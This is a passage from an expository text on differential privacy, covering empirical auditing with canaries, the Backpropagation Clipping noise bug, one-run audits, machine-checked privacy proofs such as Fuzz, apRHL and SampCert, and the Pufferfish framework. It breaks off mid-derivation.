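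Even for privacy, the proof applies to an algorithm on paper, and the code that runs may not match it. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible mismatches, including miscalibrated noise and faulty sampling of batches. Audits look for such errors by attacking the system.

### From an attack to a bound on epsilon

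A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets, x and x′, where x′ contains one extra record, and devises an attack that examines a model and guesses whether the extra record was in its training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attack answers "in". The attack's true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that M(x′) lies in S, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the probability that M(x) does. Since the definition holds for every set of outputs, it holds for this one:

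TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attack detects the record in 30% of the models trained with it and wrongly detects it in 1% of the models trained without it. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so the algorithm can't satisfy the definition with ε = 1.

The bound depends more on confident detections than on overall accuracy. If half the models contain the record, the attack above is right 64.5% of the time. An attack with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% is right 70% of the time, but it shows only that ε is at least 0.85.

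The auditor has to estimate the two rates by training many models. If the 30% and 1% come from 100 models of each type, the true rates could plausibly be 21% and 5.4%, and the bound at 95% confidence falls to about 1.4. With 10,000 models of each type, the bound rises to 3.2. An audit with 1,000 models of each type cannot prove an ε above about 5.6, even if the attack makes no mistakes, because the true false positive rate might still be nearly 0.4%.

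### Planted records and many training runs

The definition covers every possible record, so the extra record need not be realistic. Auditors plant a "canary", a record that they choose or construct because its influence on the model is easy to detect. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) takes its canaries from data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts training examples to change a model's behaviour. An example that reliably changes the model is also easy to detect. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, measures each model's error on the canary, and guesses "in" when the error is below some threshold. The auditor may choose the rest of the dataset too. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses small datasets, where an audit is more likely to detect the largest possible leak.

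Early audits of this sort left a wide gap between the proven ε and the lower bound found by attack. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated one of Jagielski's experiments with a small image classifier, the attack gave a lower bound of only 0.94 for a training method with a proven ε of 8. Either the proof greatly overstated the privacy loss or the attack was weak.

The result of an audit depends largely on how much the attacker can see. The standard proof assumes an attacker who observes the parameters after every training step, which auditors call white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the final model or its answers. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to obtain bounds close to the proven values, with far fewer training runs than earlier work.

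They saved so many runs by using what they knew about the algorithm. The bound derived above works for any algorithm, but private training adds Gaussian noise, so telling the two datasets apart should be about as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are μ apart. The auditor can estimate μ from error rates that are easy to measure, then calculate the ε it implies. For the earlier attack, with rates of 30% and 1%, μ must be at least 1.80. With δ at 0.00001, this corresponds to an ε of about 8.8 instead of 3.4, but only the larger figure depends on the Gaussian assumption.

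Black-box audits have also improved. The privacy proof holds for any initial parameters, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, started training from parameters crafted to make the canary as visible as possible. For a proven ε of 10, they reported estimates of 7.21 and 6.95 on 1,000-record samples from two standard image datasets, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets.

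### A false claim of 0.21

The most instructive audit, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022), found a mistake when it checked Backpropagation Clipping, a training method that Timothy Stevens and colleagues had published with its code in 2022. Stevens and colleagues had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

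Their canary was a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus the canary. Their attack classified 174 of the models trained without the canary, and 4,922 of those trained with it, as having been trained on it. An ε of 0.21 allows the second rate to exceed the first by about 23%, but it was 28 times as high. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They acknowledge that they trained far more models than necessary. A thousand would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

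The fault was in the code, which averaged the errors over each batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's contribution to the gradient was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. The programmers then divided the sensitivity by the batch size a second time, so the program added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in earlier software. They suggest a simple test for this one, which is to check that no batch gradient is longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity.

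### Auditing with one training run

Training even a thousand models is infeasible when a single run costs millions of dollars. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit an algorithm by running it once. The auditor prepares many canaries, perhaps thousands, and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary against the model, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and abstains on the rest.

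If the algorithm is private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

This follows from Bayes' rule. Each canary had even odds of being in the training data, so its odds given the trained model equal the probability of getting that model with the canary divided by the probability of getting it without. The definition keeps that ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so neither "in" nor "out" can have a probability above e^ε / (e^ε + 1). This limit holds even if the auditor already knows which other canaries were included, because each coin flip was independent. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads from independent coin flips, one per guess, that each land heads with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The scores may be correlated because they all come from one model, but the proof does not require them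 to be independent.

At ε = ln 3 the limit is 75%, which is how often randomized response gives the true answer in the tax survey. Steinke and colleagues show that randomized response is the worst case, so nobody can improve the limit when δ is zero. A nonzero δ adds a small correction that grows with the number of canaries.

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. Subtracting 39 correct guesses as a simple allowance for luck at 95% confidence leaves a success rate of 76.1%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.16. If the auditor had treated the canaries as a group, group privacy would have multiplied ε by 1,000 and the audit would have been uninformative.

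One run can count as evidence against the guarantee, even though no single model can violate it. The auditor has both the model and the list of coin flips that decided which canaries were included in training, so each canary is a small experiment with a known answer. Without that list, the model would be useless as evidence.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. With white-box access, they showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to unlearning.

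Much of the recent work addresses the gap between 1.8 and 4. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines why, for some algorithms, the bound seems to stay below the true ε however many canaries the auditor uses. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a better attack to raise the lower bounds by up to three times. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report bounds that match the true values for several private algorithms, including some with a nonzero δ. They say every earlier one-run method had fallen short when δ was nonzero. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, observe that turning each canary's score into "in" or "out" discards information. With white-box access, they instead add up the signals from all the canaries. The sum approximately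 follows a bell curve, and its distribution gives tighter bounds from a single run.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

In October 2026 Dorseuil and colleagues showed that many published audits had overstated their results. An attack needs a threshold, or in a one-run audit a number of guesses, and the bound depends on this choice. Many auditors had computed the bound for every choice and reported the largest. But a 95% confidence level applies to a threshold the auditor fixes in advance. When an auditor tries many thresholds, some will look better than they are by chance, and reporting the largest bound favors those. Tramèr and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing their threshold with a separate set of models, which they then discarded.

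The choice of threshold matters when auditors estimate error rates from a finite sample. Some auditors had reason to think it harmless because, in the Gaussian case, every threshold gives the same μ when the error rates are exact.

To measure the effect, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits of an algorithm whose true privacy level they knew. Reporting the maximum gave a bound above the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5%. Each such error could expose an honest developer to a false accusation. The error rate rose with more data, from usually below 5% with 100 samples per dataset to between 13% and 19% with 10,000.

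They then repeated several well-known audits and calculated the bounds both ways. For four of these audits, the table gives the average bounds over 16 repetitions at the lowest and highest proven ε they used, except for Nasr's audit, where the table stops at ε = 8.

| Audit | Proven ε | Bound by the original method | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, many runs, black-box | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
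| | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr and colleagues, many runs, white-box | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run, white-box | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, many runs, black-box | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

Jagielski and colleagues chose their threshold on separate data, so their original bounds were valid, and a more efficient method improved them. The other bounds fell, most of all where the proven ε was small, which is where privacy is supposed to be strong and an exaggerated bound is most likely to cause a false alarm. At larger proven values, the many-run audits by Nasr and by Annamalai and De Cristofaro still recover most of the proven ε, while the one-run audit recovers less than half.

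The corrected figures are probably too low. In the simulations, the valid methods exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although their confidence level allowed 5%, which suggests that tighter valid bounds exist. For now, Dorseuil and colleagues recommend splitting the scores into five parts. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part, computes the bound on the other four, and repeats this for each part. The auditor then reports the largest of the five bounds, after tightening the confidence level to account for choosing the largest.

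### Why a passed audit proves little

A differential privacy claim covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so an audit can refute it with a single pair and a single attack that break the inequality, up to the stated chance of statistical error. Confirming the claim would require trying every pair and every attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their own canary had failed to expose the bug, the claim would have been no better supported for other records, some of which might have exposed it.

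A low bound is therefore hard to interpret. A bound of 0.2 could mean that the algorithm's ε is 0.2, or that its ε is 8 and the auditor's attack is poor. Rare failures are even harder to find. An algorithm that publishes its entire dataset once in a million runs will almost certainly pass an audit of 10,000 runs, even if its developer has claimed that δ is zero.

An audit establishes the value of ε only when its lower bound matches an upper bound from a proof. The audit then shows that the proven bound is not too high, but only the proof rules out a higher ε, and it applies only if the code correctly implements the algorithm it covers. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on modern privacy software, which combines many different components, and proposes audits that also inspect the program's internals. For example, a library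 could add the correct noise unless the data contain someone born on 29 February 1904. It would pass every audit whose canaries had other birthdays, but a programmer reading the code might notice the exception at once.

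## Machine-checked proofs of differential privacy

Some published proofs of differential privacy have been wrong, and so have some published implementations of algorithms whose proofs were correct. For more than a decade, computer scientists have therefore been writing privacy proofs that software can check. The software accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules.

### An error in the sparse vector technique

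Suppose a hospital has a count of flu patients for each day of the year and wants to publish the first day on which the count reached 100. If it added noise to every count, the privacy loss under composition would grow with the number of days, because one patient who was ill for months could change many of the counts by 1. The sparse vector technique avoids this with an algorithm named Above Threshold, which adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold once and fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to each day's count. It publishes only the first day on which the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold. The total privacy loss is at most ε, however many days the algorithm checks.

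One variant also publishes the noisy count for that day. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers thought this variant was private until others found errors in the proof. Publishing the count reveals that the noisy threshold was no higher than that number, though it seems harmless because the count already contains noise.

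Suppose the first 100 counts are all 0 in one dataset and all 1 in its neighbour, and the algorithm stops on day 101 with a published count of 0 or less. This is very unlikely but possible with either dataset. The noisy threshold was then at most 0, so the first 100 noisy counts were all below 0. For any such threshold, a noisy count is e^(ε/4) times as likely to fall below it when the true count is 0 as when it is 1. Over 100 days the factor is e^(25ε), so the true privacy loss is at least 25 times the advertised one, and it grows with the number of days. Publishing the day's count with fresh noise fixes this, for a total privacy loss of 2ε.

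### Gaps between floating-point numbers

Even a correct proof often assumes that noise can take any real value, but computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, a finite set with gaps of varying size. As an exaggerated example, suppose a program can produce only the noise values −1.6, −0.7, 0.3, 1.1 and 2.4. If the true count is 412, the possible outputs are 410.4, 411.3, 412.3, 413.1 and 414.4. If it is 413, they are 411.4, 412.3, 413.3, 414.1 and 415.4. Only 412.3 appears in both lists, so any other output reveals which count is true.

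Real programs can produce far more values, but still with gaps. Ilya Mironov demonstrated the problem in 2012, and de Medeiros and colleagues note that researchers have since used floating-point numbers in a series of other attacks.

### Sensitivity as part of a type

In many programming languages every function has a type, such as "takes a list and returns a number", and the compiler rejects programs whose types do not match. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) presented Fuzz, a language whose function types also include sensitivity. Each type in Fuzz has a measure of the distance between its values. The distance between two databases is the number of rows by which they differ, and the distance between two numbers is the absolute difference. A function has sensitivity c if it magnifies distances by at most a factor of c.

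The type checker finds the sensitivity of a whole program by multiplying and adding the sensitivities of its parts. Doubling a number has sensitivity 2, and so does x + x, because x appears twice. The checker treats access to the data as a resource that each use consumes, an idea from linear logic.

Differential privacy is a special case of sensitivity. If the distance between two output distributions is defined as the largest logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, a program is ε-differentially private exactly when its sensitivity to the database is at most ε. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to a number has sensitivity ε under this distance.

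This small program compares the number of patients over 40 with twice the number of smokers. The right-hand column gives its sensitivity to the patient database d.

| Line | Sensitivity to d |
|---|---|
| n = size(filter over40 d) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| m = 2 × size(filter smoker d) | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| a ← addNoise(n) | ε × 1 = ε |
| b ← addNoise(m) | ε × 2 = 2ε |
| return a − b | nothing further |
| Whole program | ε + 2ε = 3ε |

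Filtering a database has sensitivity 1 because one extra patient adds at most one row to the result, and counting the rows also has sensitivity 1. The last line uses none of the privacy budget because it only post-processes noisy values. If it returned n instead, the privacy loss would be infinite.

The checker also stops an analyst from scaling up an answer to make it stand out above the noise. If a query returns 1,000 when John Doe is over 40 and 0 otherwise, its sensitivity is 1,000, so it needs 1,000 times as much noise as a query that returns 1 or 0. A subtler danger is a filter that runs forever on one patient's row, because whether the program finishes reveals whether that patient is in the database. One of the remedies that Reed and Pierce consider is a time limit for each row.

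Fuzz requires the sensitivity to be a fixed number known in advance. In k-means clustering, which repeatedly moves a set of centres towards nearby data points, the privacy loss depends on the number of rounds. A Fuzz programmer therefore has to write a separate program for each number of rounds, such as one for two rounds with a privacy loss of 6ε. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2013) extends the language so that types can refer to values the program receives when it runs. In the extended language, DFuzz, a single k-means program has a privacy loss of 3iε for i rounds.

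Gaussian noise requires a nonzero δ, which neither language supports because δ does not scale like a distance. By group privacy, doubling the size of a change doubles ε but more than doubles δ. *DUET* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019) solved this by splitting the language in two. One part tracks sensitivity and allows scaling, while the other tracks ε and δ and only adds them. A program passes from the first to the second by adding noise.

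Duet can check a private version of gradient descent. With m training examples, the gradient of a suitable error function has a sensitivity of 1/m, and each noisy step is (ε, δ)-differentially private. A rule for loops applies advanced composition, but with a looser formula than the one given earlier, so ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 give a total ε of about 10.5 instead of 6.3. Programmers must also state the sensitivity when they add noise, and the checker rejects the program if it derives a larger one. Backpropagation Clipping understated the sensitivity in this way, by a factor of 4,096. However, Duet assumes the sensitivities of its built-in functions, including the gradient, without checking them.

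### Reasoning about two runs at once

The sparse vector technique defeats these type systems because its proof needs more than sensitivity and composition. Barthe and colleagues instead used a relational logic, apRHL, whose statements concern two programs running side by side. A statement, or judgement, has the form

⊢ c₁ ∼⟨ε, δ⟩ c₂ : Φ ⇒ Ψ.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the programs, Φ is a relation between their starting states, and Ψ is a relation between their final states. For differential privacy, c₁ and c₂ are the same program, Φ holds when the datasets are neighbours, and Ψ holds when the outputs are equal.

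Two independent runs of a randomized program will rarely produce equal outputs, so the judgement is interpreted using couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs whose first members follow one distribution and whose second members follow the other. For two fair coin tosses, one coupling makes the coins always match and another makes them always differ. The approximate version uses two joint distributions, both containing only pairs that satisfy Ψ. The first matches the first original distribution in its first members, and the second matches the second original distribution in its second members. The probability of any event under the first joint distribution is at most e^ε times its probability under the second, plus δ.

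In practice, a proof consists of choosing how to pair up the random draws. Suppose the first run adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to a whole number e₁ to get y₁, and the second adds the same kind of noise to e₂ to get y₂. (The logic uses a whole-number version of the Laplace distribution.) The Laplace rule lets the prover choose any whole number k and assume that

y₁ + k = y₂, at a cost of |k + e₁ − e₂| · ε.

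With k = 0, the outputs are equal and the privacy loss is the usual one for Laplace noise. With k = e₂ − e₁, both runs draw the same noise, so the outputs still differ by e₂ − e₁ and the privacy loss is zero.

Under the sequencing rule, if one step leads from Φ to some relation Θ with privacy parameters (ε, δ), and the next leads from Θ to Ψ with parameters (ε′, δ′), then the two together lead from Φ to Ψ with parameters (ε + ε′, δ + δ′). Ordinary composition is the case in which Θ and Ψ are both equality of outputs. The logic is more powerful than ordinary composition because Θ can be another relation, such as one number being exactly 1 larger than the other.

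This freedom allows a short proof for Above Threshold. For each day i, the proof pairs the draws so that whenever the first run publishes i, the second does too.

1. Both runs start from the same threshold. Choose k = 1, so that the noisy thresholds satisfy T₂ = T₁ + 1. The noise has scale 2/ε, so this costs ε/2.
2. On each day before i, let both runs draw the same noise, at no cost. The true counts differ by at most 1, so the noisy counts do too. If S₁ < T₁, then S₂ ≤ S₁ + 1 < T₁ + 1 = T₂. If the first run does not stop, neither does the second.
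3. On day i, choose k = 1 again, so that S₂ = S₁ + 1. The true counts may already differ by 1 in the wrong direction, so the shift is at most 2. With noise of scale 4/ε, it costs at most ε/2. If S₁ ≥ T₁, then S₂ ≥ T₂, and both runs stop.

The total is ε, so the probability of publishing day i in the first run is at most e^ε times the probability in the second. Summing over days gives the inequality that defines differential privacy. The earlier days add nothing to the total, so their number does not matter. The proof also shows why the faulty variant fails, since publishing the noisy count safely would require S₁ = S₂, and step 3 has already made them differ by 1.

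Barthe and colleagues had long believed this kind of logic could not handle such examples. They checked the proof in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant. An earlier method by Barthe and colleagues turns a randomized program into a non-randomized one that simulates both runs and tracks the privacy loss in a counter, so standard verification tools can check it. *Fuzzi* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2019) combines types like those of Fuzz with apRHL, and can verify both ordinary programs and low-level algorithms such as the sparse vector technique.

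### One checker for privacy and auctions

Judgements of the same form can express properties other than privacy. *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015) presents a type system called HOARe² that also verifies truthfulness in auctions, the property that no bidder can gain by misreporting what an item is worth to them. Truthfulness is a property of two runs of the same auction, one in which a bidder reports honestly and one in which the same bidder reports something else. The bidder's expected payoff must be at least as high in the honest run.

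In HOARe², a type can describe a pair of values, one from each of two runs of a program, such as two whole numbers that differ by at most k. Differential privacy becomes a type for functions whose output distributions on neighbouring inputs are within (ε, δ) of each other, and truthfulness becomes an inequality between two expected values. An automatic solver checks the resulting conditions. Barthe and colleagues verified randomized auctions this way, along with an algorithm that uses differential privacy to recommend actions to the players of a game.

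One reason for machine-checking proofs about auctions was that an auction's incentives work only if bidders believe in them. A bidder who cannot follow the mechanism may bid unpredictably or stay away, even if the mechanism is truthful. Trust matters for privacy too, but a patient's record receives the same protection whether or not the patient believes the proof.

### SampCert

The systems described so far assume a perfect source of Laplace or Gaussian noise. SampCert, which de Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, also verifies the programs that generate the noise. It contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of mathematics.

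SampCert avoids floating-point numbers by using whole-number versions of the two distributions. In the discrete Laplace distribution with scale t, the probability of a whole number z is proportional to e^(−|z|/t). Every whole number is a possible output for every true count, so there are no gaps in the outputs that could reveal the count.

One of its samplers repeats a biased coin flip until it fails, uses the number of successes as the size of the noise, and flips a fair coin for the sign. It has to discard the result "minus zero" and start again, because otherwise zero could come up in two ways and would be 2e^ε times as likely as 1, instead of e^ε times. Omitting this step would raise an ε of 0.1 to about 0.79. To prove the loop correct, de Medeiros and colleagues show that the probability of each result reaches the right value after a certain number of repetitions and then stays there.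 The Gaussian sampler was harder, and its privacy proof uses Fourier analysis, which the Lean library already contained.

Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's verified samplers in its differential privacy products but has not deployed the verified queries, such as histograms, partly because they would be harder to fit into its existing database software. The verified Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation by the researchers who designed the algorithm. SampCert also has two Laplace samplers, each faster for some amounts of noise. The program can switch between them safely because their distributions are proven identical.

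For anyone who wants to copy differential privacy, the most useful part of SampCert is its abstract interface. Many definitions of privacy now exist, and de Medeiros and colleagues did not want to repeat every proof for each one. They listed what a definition with a single parameter γ must supply:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Property | A statement of what it means for an algorithm to satisfy the definition at γ |
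| Monotonicity | An algorithm that satisfies it at γ also satisfies it at any larger value |
| Adaptive composition | Running an algorithm at γ₁, then one at γ₂ that may depend on the first output, satisfies it at γ₁ + γ₂ |
| Post-processing | Computing on the output without access to the data leaves γ unchanged |
| Constants | An algorithm that always gives the same output satisfies it at 0 |
| Link to approximate DP | For every ε and every δ above zero, some value of γ guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy |

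A programmer can then write one proof that holds for every privacy definition that fits the interface. The proof for a histogram with n bins takes fewer than 50 lines. It allots γ/n to each bin and adds up the privacy losses. It holds for differential privacy with δ = 0 and for zero-concentrated differential privacy, a close relative of Rényi differential privacy. The ordinary (ε, δ) definition does not fit the interface because it has two parameters. The privacy of the sparse vector technique does not follow from the interface's listed properties, so SampCert contains a separate proof for it.

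The last requirement is the only one that excludes empty definitions. A definition that counted every algorithm as private at every γ, including one that publishes the whole dataset, would still satisfy monotonicity, composition, post-processing and the rule for constants. De Medeiros and colleagues never use the link in their general proofs, and they consider it safe for someone studying weaker definitions to remove it. But anyone adapting the list to copyright or honesty would need a replacement, such as a theorem connecting γ to the harm in question. The composition requirement is also demanding, and individual fairness fails it.

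SampCert covers only distributions over countable sets, such as the whole numbers, while most pen-and-paper proofs about private training use continuous Gaussian noise. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, partly fills this gap with a library for another proof assistant. The library proves that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a quantity of sensitivity r gives a Rényi divergence of order α of at most αr²/(2σ²). It also includes several rules for converting such bounds to ε and δ, and a bound for stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian noise and randomly sampled batches. Sato calls this last bound rough, so developers who rely on tighter calculations still depend on proofs outside the library.

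### The cost of a checked proof

Machine-checked proofs can take a lot of work. Fitting zero-concentrated differential privacy into SampCert's interface took about 3,000 lines, although the argument closely follows a published one. Outside privacy, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI systems are reducing the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One of the proofs establishes that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These results are only indirect evidence about how much work privacy proofs will take, because a memory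 error shows up in a single run, whereas differential privacy compares two distributions. But much of the work in SampCert went into translating known arguments into Lean, and that should become easier too.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A checked proof still depends on some unverified code. One way to run SampCert's programs adds 57 lines of C++ that users must trust, including a function that reads random bytes from the operating system. If those bytes were predictable, an attacker could work out the noise and subtract it. The C++ is far less code than a whole privacy library, and an expert can read it in an afternoon. Users must also trust Lean and the compilers that translate its programs.

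The proof also covers only what its model of the program includes. The coin-flipping sampler takes longer to produce large noise than small noise, so someone who could time it precisely might estimate the noise. The model includes the number the sampler outputs but not its running time, so the theorem holds even if the system leaks information through timing. De Medeiros and colleagues hope to rule out such leaks in future work.

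A proof assistant cannot check whether the definition of privacy suits the data. It will accept a valid proof for ε = 50 as well as one for ε = 0.1, though ε = 50 is a much weaker guarantee. SampCert represents databases as lists and defines two as neighbours if they differ by one entry, so a patient with many entries gets only the weaker protection that applies to a group of entries. Someone has to decide which pairs of datasets should count as neighbours before a privacy proof can be written.

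## Pufferfish: changing what is protected and from whom

Differential privacy treats two datasets as neighbours when they differ in one person's record. That suits a survey of strangers, but in many datasets one person's record contains clues about other people. In 2012, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala introduced a framework called Pufferfish, which lets the designer of a privacy definition choose which facts to protect and what attackers may believe beforehand. It grew out of a theorem they had published the year before.

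### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that any algorithm that is even slightly useful fails to meet this kind of goal for some population.

The theorem's usefulness requirement is very weak: there only need to be two datasets that someone could tell apart using the algorithm's output. Slides from a course at Duke University (2012) give the example of an algorithm that can distinguish tables with fewer than 100 rows from tables with more than a billion. Any count with Laplace noise also meets the requirement, because two true counts can be so far apart that the noise hardly matters.

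In the theorem's yes-or-no case, the secret is true in dataset D₁ and false in dataset D₂. If someone who sees the output of M can tell with probability at least c which dataset was the input, then under some probability distribution over datasets, an attacker starts with even odds on the secret and guesses it correctly with probability at least c after seeing the output.

To prove it, let the data be D₁ or D₂ with equal probability, and let the attacker know this. If Bob has a disease in D₁ but not in D₂, the attacker initially has a 50% chance of guessing his status. With probability c, the output reveals which dataset was used, and therefore whether Bob is ill. If Bob is ill in both datasets, take a third in which he is healthy. M's output on the third cannot closely resemble its outputs on both D₁ and D₂, so M must partly separate the third from at least one of them. Suppose the data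 is equally likely to be the third dataset or that one. If M separates D₁ and D₂ perfectly, the attacker can then guess Bob's status correctly at least 75% of the time.

The proof depends on allowing any distribution, however strange. In the Duke example, the distribution might be one in which either the table has 50 rows and Bob is sick, or it has two billion rows and Bob is healthy. A definition that limits what attackers can infer and still permits useful outputs must therefore rule out some distributions. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had reached a similar conclusion by another route. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) reports that, because of these results, researchers generally consider guarantees about an attacker's inferences impossible to achieve.

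### A contagious disease

The troublesome distribution can also be realistic. Suppose a disease is so contagious that either all ten members of Bob's family have it or none do. A hospital publishes the number of cases in the family with Laplace noise at ε = 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The true count is 0 or 10, so an attacker who guesses "all ill" whenever the published number exceeds 5 is right 99.7% of the time.

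The hospital has satisfied differential privacy. If Bob is ill, deleting his record changes the count from 10 to 9, and the two output distributions are close, as the definition requires. But a count of 9 reveals his illness just as surely, so the dataset without his record isn't the harmless standard of comparison it was supposed to be. Bai and colleagues point out that if one contagious person can affect everybody's record, the only safe comparison is with an empty dataset. Meeting that standard would make the output useless, because it would have to look much the same as if there were no data.

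### Secrets, pairs and priors

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, ask an expert in the application, such as an epidemiologist, to specify three things:

- a set of potential secrets, which are statements about the data such as "Bob has cancer";
- a set of pairs of secrets that attackers should be unable to tell apart, where the two secrets in a pair cannot both be true;
- a set of priors, which are probability distributions over datasets, each representing what one possible attacker believes.

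An algorithm M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every pair (s₁, s₂), every possible output ω, and every prior θ that gives both secrets a positive probability,

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ],

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. Unlike in differential privacy, the dataset itself is random here, and each side of the inequality averages over all the datasets in which a secret is true.

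The choice of pairs can specify precisely what is protected. A hospital could pair "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but leave out the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". Attackers could then learn that Bob is ill but not which of the two diseases he has. An employer could pair neighbouring salary ranges so that nobody can determine a salary to within 10,000 dollars. A business could protect a total that belongs to no single record, such as its annual sales.

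Bayes' rule turns the inequality into a statement about beliefs:

Pr[s₁ | ω, θ] / Pr[s₂ | ω, θ] = (Pr[ω | s₁, θ] / Pr[ω | s₂, θ]) · (Pr[s₁ | θ] / Pr[s₂ | θ]).

The last factor is the attacker's odds before seeing the output. The definition keeps the preceding factor between e^−ε and e^ε. If an attacker initially thinks cancer is three times as likely as AIDS, at ε = 0.1 the output can only move those odds to between 2.7 and 3.3.

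For Bob's family, the hospital would pair "Bob is ill" with "Bob is healthy" and use priors in which each household is all ill or all well, independently of other households. Bob's status now changes the count by 10, so the Laplace noise must be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of about 14 at ε = 1. That noise hides whether the family is ill but is small relative to a count for a whole city. The hospital can publish the city's count because it assumes that infection stays within households.

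### Differential privacy as a special case

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that Pufferfish is equivalent to differential privacy, with the same ε and δ = 0, for a particular choice of pairs and priors. The pairs match "Bob's record is in the data and has value t" with "Bob's record is not in the data", for every person and every value t. The priors are all distributions in which each person's presence and record are independent of everyone else's.

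Differential privacy implies the Pufferfish guarantee when the priors treat people's records as independent. The other people's records then have the same distribution whichever secret about Bob is true, and because the differential privacy inequality holds for each possible set of those records, it also holds on average. The converse holds because the priors include attackers who are certain of every record except Bob's. Such an attacker has nothing to average over, so the Pufferfish inequality is the differential privacy inequality for one pair of neighbours.

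If the expert adds any prior with correlated records, the equivalence with differential privacy fails, because some differentially private algorithm then leaks more than ε allows. If the expert adds every possible prior, M must have nearly the same output distribution on any two datasets, however different, so its output is useless.

Earlier publications can also create correlations. Suppose an agency holds 100 counts and has already published the exact sum of each adjacent pair (the first and second, the second and third, and so on), perhaps because a law required it. Anyone who learned one count could work out the rest. The agency then publishes all 100 counts with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which has a standard deviation of 14. Combined with the sums, each noisy count gives a separate estimate of the first count, and the average of these 100 estimates has a standard deviation of only 1.4.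 This is consistent with the composition theorem, since the exact sums have no finite ε, but the agency may have expected the noise to protect the counts better.

### A dataset and its decoy

Every Pufferfish definition survives post-processing, but composition can fail completely. Bai and colleagues show this with an algorithm that publishes the real dataset next to a decoy. The only secrets are "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy", and there is a single prior. The algorithm draws the decoy from that prior, restricted to datasets in which Bob's status is the opposite of his real one. It always puts the dataset in which Bob is ill on the left.

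If A is a dataset in which Bob is ill and B is one in which he is healthy, the algorithm publishes the pair (A, B) with probability

Pr[A | ill] · Pr[B | healthy]

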